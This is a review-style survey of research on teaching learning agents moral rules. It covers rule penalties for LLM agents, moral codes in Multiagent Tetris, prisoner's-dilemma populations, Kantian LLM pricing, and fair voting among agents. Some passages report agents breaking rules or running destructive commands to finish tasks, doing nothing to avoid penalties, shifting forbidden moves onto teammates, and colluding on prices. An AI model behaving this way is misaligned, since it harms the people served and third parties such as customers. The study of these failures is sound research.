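In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) apply a similar separation to language models that carry out tasks for people, such as phoning a bank. An agent can settle a billing dispute even if it calls outside business hours or skips a required identity check. A reward for the result doesn't penalize such breaches, and may encourage them if they make the task easier.

The method uses a program to check every action against a list of rules. The program attaches a penalty to each action that breaks a rule and a credit to each action that fulfills one. These signals are scaled separately from the reward for the result before the two are combined, so that neither overwhelms the other. The separation helps because the training algorithm has the model attempt one task several times and reinforces whatever the better attempts did. If all the attempts fail, they earn the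 same reward, and the model learns nothing from that reward. But some of the failed attempts will have broken rules and others not, so the model can still learn from the penalties which attempts to prefer.

On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on results broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, they almost never did and still completed most tasks. Li and Shi also trained a small model to work in a real command-line environment, where the penalties covered destructive commands such as deleting a database:

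| Averages over five runs | With penalties | Result only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The difference in completed tasks was within the variation between runs. But both models failed at about nine tasks in ten. The result therefore shows that penalties can reduce the harm done by an agent that rarely succeeds, but it is little evidence of how much they would reduce the number of tasks a capable agent completes. None of the tests used live calls. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.

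The penalty also failed without a reward for the result. The model's success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the surest way to avoid a penalty. Agents in Multiagent Tetris can't stop playing, but those that learned only about permissibility cleared no rows.

Unlike the filter in Tetris, this method adds the two signals together, and nothing afterwards blocks a forbidden action. That may be why violations became rare but didn't disappear. The drop in violations also supports the point about equal weights, since a sum of two signals can teach a rule if the designer keeps the penalty strong enough to affect learning.

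### The case for weighing

A filter treats every forbidden move alike, whether it takes one point from a teammate or fifty. An agent that weighs harms against benefits can tell these cases apart, and it still has a best option when the filter would forbid every move. It may also find ways to avoid harm that a rule-following agent misses.

Dargasz tested this in another version of the bridge world. The robot had to deliver a package without pushing people off the bridge, and to rescue anyone who fell into the water. One robot followed rules learned from a simulated moral judge, including that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing people if the two duties conflict. The other learned from a single reward that added up delivery, pushing and rescue, with the moral duties weighted heavily enough to come first. Both delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes and rescued somebody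 in every episode in which a person fell in. But the robot that followed rules pushed 44 people off the bridge, while the one trained on a single reward pushed none.

All 44 pushes happened when somebody on the bridge stood between the robot and a person in the water. The rule-following robot gave priority to the duty to rescue and went straight ahead. The other robot had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people tended to fall in, and sometimes went there beforehand. It needed no rule for either behaviour, because both followed from adding up the consequences.

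This skill depended on the details of the world the robot had trained in. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the weighing robot rescued people in only 61 of the 791 episodes where somebody needed rescuing. To fix it, she had to recalculate the weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and retrain the whole robot. The rule-following robot also did badly after the change, with 99 rescues in 396 such episodes, but she could fix it by replacing only the part that carries out rescues. On a larger map, calculating the weight took longer than the two-hour limit, but she could still train the rule-following robot.

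Both robots put moral duties strictly first, and this too can be wasteful. In a further test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. Both robots took the shortest way to the person, although a slightly longer one passed the delivery point. With a lower weight on the speed of the rescue, the second robot could have learned to deliver the package on the way. The first robot ignores the delivery once a duty applies, so no weight would change its behaviour.

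For a team in Multiagent Tetris, weighing would mean deciding how much damage to a teammate a cleared row justifies. If one row were worth 5 points of damage, an agent could clear a row when doing so did 1 point of damage to its teammate, but not when it did 6. A team that would otherwise clear two rows a game has a strong reason to want such a rule. It could also use the budget of Singh and colleagues and allow, for example, ten damaging moves per game, which would limit how often an agent harms its teammate but not how badly. Weighing would require the trainer to report the size of each loss as well as whether one occurred. Alkoby and colleagues propose graded verdicts of this kind as the next step for their method.

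## Teams whose members follow different codes

Alkoby and colleagues assume that the people on a team share one consistent view of what is permissible, and that an agent learns this view without judging it. Both assumptions are doubtful when agents that are strangers to each other form a team, because their designers may have taught them different codes.

Even a single agent can receive opposite verdicts on the same move if its trainers follow different codes. Suppose one trainer follows simple morality and another follows global morality, and agent 2 creates a red-blue pair. The first trainer objects because agent 1 loses a point, and the second approves because the total rises. If the agent's model of permissibility adopts the more frequent verdict, the agent learns the code of whichever trainer presses the button more often. Giving each agent its own trainer removes the contradiction,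 but the two players may then follow different codes on the same board.

### A restrained player and a free one

Suppose that in every round each player gets one chance to create the pair it likes at the other's expense. For agent 1 that is red-green (+1 for itself, −2 for agent 2), and for agent 2 it is red-blue (+2 for itself, −1 for agent 1). Each player takes its chance if its code allows it, and otherwise places a block that changes nothing. One round then has these results:

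| Agent 1's code | Agent 2's code | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | Permissive | −1 | +2 |
| Permissive | Simple | +1 | −2 |
| Global | Global | −1 | +2 |
| Relative | Relative | −1 | +2 |

When only one player follows simple morality, that player bears all the losses, because its code protects the other player and only the other player's code could protect it.

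Agreeing on a code does not always help. Agent 1 loses just as much when the whole team follows global or relative morality as when it alone is restrained.

The example assumes that players take every chance to raise their own affinity, but the players in Multiagent Tetris do not. Suppose instead that each player creates thirty mixed pairs without regard to its own tastes. If both are permissive and the three kinds of pair are equally common, agent 1 ends with 40 points and agent 2 with 20. If agent 1 follows simple morality and replaces its ten red-green pairs with five red-blue and five green-blue ones, it ends with 35 and agent 2 with 55. Agent 1's restraint thus loses it only 5 points and gains its teammate 35.

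A player can also leave a move its code forbids to a teammate who is free to make it. Suppose clearing a row would remove one green-blue pair, which costs both players points. Simple morality forbids agent 1 to clear the row, but agent 1 may fill every gap except the last and let agent 2 finish. The team scores the row and agent 2 still loses its point, but agent 1 has not broken its code. Alkoby and colleagues did not test mixed codes, so nobody knows how many rows such a team would clear.

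An agent that only learns verdicts cannot conclude that its code is unsuitable for a particular teammate. A designer could make the code conditional, so that agent 1 may damage a teammate that has just damaged it. Agent 1 could then answer a red-blue pair with a red-green one, which returns both players to 0. But if agent 2 follows the same rule, it may respond with another red-blue pair, so one mistake can start a feud that neither code would end. With this preference table the feud does no lasting damage, because each move and its reply cancel out, but with other preferences both players could keep losing.

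### Nine kinds of learner in one population

Experiments with mixed populations have used a simpler game. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, trained groups of 16 agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. As with the earlier payoffs, only permissive morality would let an agent switch from cooperating to defecting.

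Tennant and colleagues gave each kind of agent its own reward:

| Agent | Reward in one game |
|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | its own payoff plus its partner's |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Four antisocial types of agent receive the reverse of these moral rewards. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent receives the negative of the total, and the aggressive agent receives 5 for defecting. Of the nine types, the kind agent comes closest to simple morality, and the selfish agent resembles a permissive agent with a private reward.

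Each population had eight agents of one kind and one of each other kind. In every episode, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game, chose a partner, which could not refuse, and played one game with it. The agents learned both which partners to choose and which moves to make, over 30,000 episodes and 20 runs.

By the end, about 70% of moves were cooperative when utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, compared with about 60% when deontological agents were. The deontological agents almost always cooperated, and the other defections came from the partners they chose. They preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which consistently defected against them.

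Tennant and colleagues explain this choice by the way the norm works. An agent can break it only by defecting against a partner that has cooperated, so a habitual defector is the safest partner. In training, every agent made a random move in 5% of its games, and half of those moves were defections. Against a cooperator, a deontological agent would therefore lose an average of 0.125 points per game (2.5% of 5). It would lose nothing against a defector, even when exploited, because the norm covers only its own conduct. The reward formula didn't favor cooperating with a defector, but the agent did so anyway.

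The deontological agents did well by their own standard but earned the fewest game points of all nine kinds. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially many points when deontological agents were the majority. This resembles leaving the last gap in a row to a permissive teammate, but it does more damage. In both cases, an agent follows its own code by leaving the harm to another agent.

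Utilitarian agents were open to exploitation for a different reason. Cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 points to 4, all of which go to the defector. A utilitarian agent therefore does best by cooperating even with a partner that always defects. Selfish agents often chose utilitarian partners. In general, the prosocial agents earned fewer game points than the selfish and antisocial ones. The guilt-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues were similarly easy to exploit.

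Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, except in the population with an equality majority, where they cooperated about 40% of the time, roughly as often as the equality agents did. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues conclude that equality agents can steer selfish ones towards cooperation. However, the overall rate of cooperation was lower with an equality majority than with any other prosocial majority, because mutual defection satisfies an equality agent as fully as mutual cooperation does.

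The agents could respond only to a partner's last move, and each moral agent ignored its own interests unless its reward formula included them. Tennant and colleagues propose combining moral and selfish rewards as a next step. It is unclear how many of these results would carry over to a fixed team, because the most striking one depends on agents choosing their partners, which the players in Multiagent Tetris can't do.

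### Acting as if everyone did the same

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Economists have turned a version of this idea into a preference that an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree. In Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, its core is

utility = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the agent expects the other to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same)

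The full formula also subtracts penalties for being behind or ahead, as in inequity aversion. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it considers only what would happen if both acted alike.

In a typical prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Without the inequality penalties, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q should cooperate if κ is at least (1 + q)/(3 + q). The threshold is 1/2 for a partner certain to cooperate and 1/3 for one certain to defect. An agent with κ above 1/2 therefore cooperates with everyone, including partners that always defect.

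Between the two thresholds, the agent does the reverse of reciprocating. At κ = 0.4, it cooperates only if it thinks its partner has at most a one-in-three chance of cooperating, and it defects against more reliable partners. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the agent's Kantian concern outweighs only the smaller temptation.

Lu and colleagues used formulas of this kind to calculate the best choices in simple games, then trained copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on the results. One copy learned selfish preferences and another Kantian ones. They then had the models set prices for two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish model charged the price that game theory predicts for self-interested sellers, and the Kantian model charged well below it. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than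 the predicted price, but the Kantian model raised its price less. The original GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would.

The pricing game also shows that team membership matters. If the two sellers counted as teammates, simple morality would forbid either from undercutting the other. The result would be a cartel that harms customers, whom the code does not cover.

An agent with this kind of Kantian preference can apply the formula to any partner, whether or not the partner shares the preference. But if κ is high, the agent gets nothing back from a partner that defects.

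Lu and colleagues also measured the untrained models, and their figures suggest how uneven a mixed team could be without anybody planning it. In a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move, they compared GPT-4o with 112 people from an earlier experiment:

| Share who cooperate | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| after the other has cooperated | 31% | 98% |
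| after the other has defected | 6% | 2% |

If a person and GPT-4o played each other this way, the model would cooperate and be exploited in about 67% of the games in which it moved first (0.97 × 0.69). The person would hardly ever be exploited. GPT-4o also cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, while people cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating was higher. Two smaller models from the same company, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. A designer who teamed one of them with GPT-4o would get an unrestrained player and a restrained one without having chosen a code for either.

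*Kant-Q* builds the Kantian idea into the learning itself. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, have each agent estimate the value of an action on the assumption that everyone takes it:

1. All agents choose an action at the same time.
2. Each learns its own reward and whether everybody chose the same action, but not what the others did if they differed.
3. If all the actions matched, each agent updates its estimate for that action. Otherwise it learns nothing from the step.
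4. When it stops exploring, each agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

One repeated prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and future rewards counted 10% less per round of delay. Cooperating forever was worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, while defecting together once and cooperating afterwards was worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The estimates approached these values, and the agents always cooperated. Ordinary learners that pursued their own reward always defected.

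A Kant-Q agent's estimates never include the case in which a lone defector profits. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents' estimates approach the same values if the game is symmetric and the agents keep matching on every action often enough.

They also tested the method on a simulated fishery. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Taking 10 tons each month is therefore sustainable. With five agents over twelve months, they found:

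| What the agents learn from | Catch per agent | Months the lake lasted | Equality (1 = equal catches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, exploring together | 120 tons | 12 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, exploring separately | 50 tons | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Own catch only | 20 tons | 1 | 0.90 |
| Team's average catch, with less exploration | 113 tons | 12 | 0.70 |

Kant-Q agents achieved the same result in a team of 200 when they explored together, meaning that they agreed beforehand on a random seed, a number that makes all their random choices identical. Without a shared seed, these choices hardly ever matched. Each agent had eight possible catches and chose at random half the time, so the chance that all five agents in a smaller team picked a particular catch that none of them favoured was (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million per step, and training lasted a million steps.

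Kant-Q is a poor fit for ad hoc teamwork because its agents must agree on a seed. They also need teammates that use Kant-Q, both during training and afterwards. A trained Kant-Q agent that meets a habitual defector keeps cooperating and earns 0 every round. If the defector is there from the start of training, the agents can match only on defection, so the Kant-Q agent never updates its estimate for cooperation and its behaviour depends on its starting values. Under the method's update rule, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma above whose estimates began between 0 and 1 would learn to defect, while one whose estimates for cooperation began at 20 would cooperate forever. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and acting selfishly if they are not.

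The method also assumes that everyone values a shared action equally, which is untrue in Multiagent Tetris. If both players create a green-blue pair, agent 1 gains 4 points and agent 2 gains 2. If both create a red-blue pair, agent 1 loses 2 and agent 2 gains 4. Agent 1 would therefore want everyone to create green-blue pairs, while agent 2 would prefer red-blue ones. Even if both were sincere Kantians, they would disagree about the rule, and the team would still need a way to choose one.

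### Settling on one code

One approach, from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, is to give each moral theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is right, and weigh its verdicts by that credence instead of picking one theory. A learning agent could train one model of permissibility for each code and combine the models' predictions, weighted by its credence in each code.

Suppose a two-player team gives global, relative and simple morality a credence of one third each, and permits a move if codes with more than half the total credence permit it. Apart from ties, relative morality permits every move that global or simple morality permits, so at least two codes permit any such move. The team therefore forbids only the moves that global and simple morality both forbid, plus the tied moves in which the mover gains exactly what its teammate loses. These forbidden moves make up three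 eighths of all directions on the plane of gains and losses. Global and simple morality each forbid half, so the compromise is laxer than either.

Counting verdicts ignores how much is at stake. If agent 2 gains 12 points from its long blue block and agent 1 loses one, simple morality's objection counts as much as it would if agent 1 lost 50. The team could instead weight each verdict by the points at stake. The move would then have 1 point against it under simple morality and 11 points in its favour under global morality, so it would pass unless the credence in simple morality was above 11/12. Someone who believes in simple morality may reply that damage to a teammate is far worse than a missed gain of the same size, and credences alone can't settle how to convert one theory's points into another's.

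Team members who are each certain of a different code need a fair procedure more than an average of their codes. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, propose giving everyone an equal say. A bandit is a problem in which agents repeatedly choose among the same options without knowing at first what reward each will give. Here every choice affects all the agents, who may receive different rewards. With N agents, each controls 1/N of the probability used to choose an option and assigns its whole share to its favourite.

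Their example has three agents and two options. Two agents get 1 point from option A and nothing from B, and the third gets 1 point from B and nothing from A:

| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Highest total | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest inequality | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the team maximizes total points, the third agent never gets the outcome it prefers. If it minimizes inequality, every agent expects half a point, but each of the two agents in the majority has less influence than the third.

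Caiata and colleagues prove that an equal say gives each of N agents at least 1/N of the most it could expect if it decided alone. They also provide a method for learning each agent's favourites, and its mistakes make up a shrinking share of all rounds. In their experiments, rules aimed at outcomes made agents' influence less equal, while an equal say reduced total reward and equality of outcomes only slightly.

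A team in Multiagent Tetris could use the procedure to choose its code for each game. In the rounds described earlier, agent 1 does best if the team shares simple or permissive morality, and agent 2 does best if it shares global or relative morality. If both agents had an equal say, the team might follow simple morality in half its games and global morality in the other half. Agent 1 would then lose an average of half a point per round, and agent 2 would gain an average of one point. The team's total would average 0.5 points per round, compared with 1 if it always followed global morality.

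Agent 1's average loss also falls short of the guarantee, since it would get 0 if it decided alone. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, but affinities can be. But neither agent can gain by exaggerating, as it could when a team adds up reported affinities. An agent's share goes to whichever code it names, so naming anything but its real favourite only hurts it.

The agents would still have to learn several codes and know which one applies in the current game. An equal say also doesn't determine which codes can be voted for, or whether the votes belong to the agents or to the people they work for. In the procedure of Caiata and colleagues, an agent can't move its share to a second choice that everyone could accept. They defend this with the example of two children choosing car seats. If one child always gets their second choice while the other alternates between their first and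 third, both may be equally satisfied on average, but only the child who alternates ever sits in front.

Some evidence about people suggests that the procedure matters in itself. Caiata and colleagues cite an account by the psychologists Lind and Tyler of a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because nobody had listened to her evidence. The example concerns a judge, so it is only indirect evidence of what people would accept from software teammates.

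People also care about outcomes, and some will accept a loss to reject an unfair one. In the human data that Lu and colleagues used, one player could propose to keep 85 points and leave the other 15. If the other refused, both got 10. About a fifth of the people said they would refuse, giving up 5 points to make the proposer lose 75. Only 4% said they would refuse a 60–40 split. Compared with accepting the 85–15 split, refusing harms both players, and the proposer far more, so global, relative and simple morality would all forbid it. A team that applied one of these codes to its human members too would take away a sanction that some of them are willing to use.
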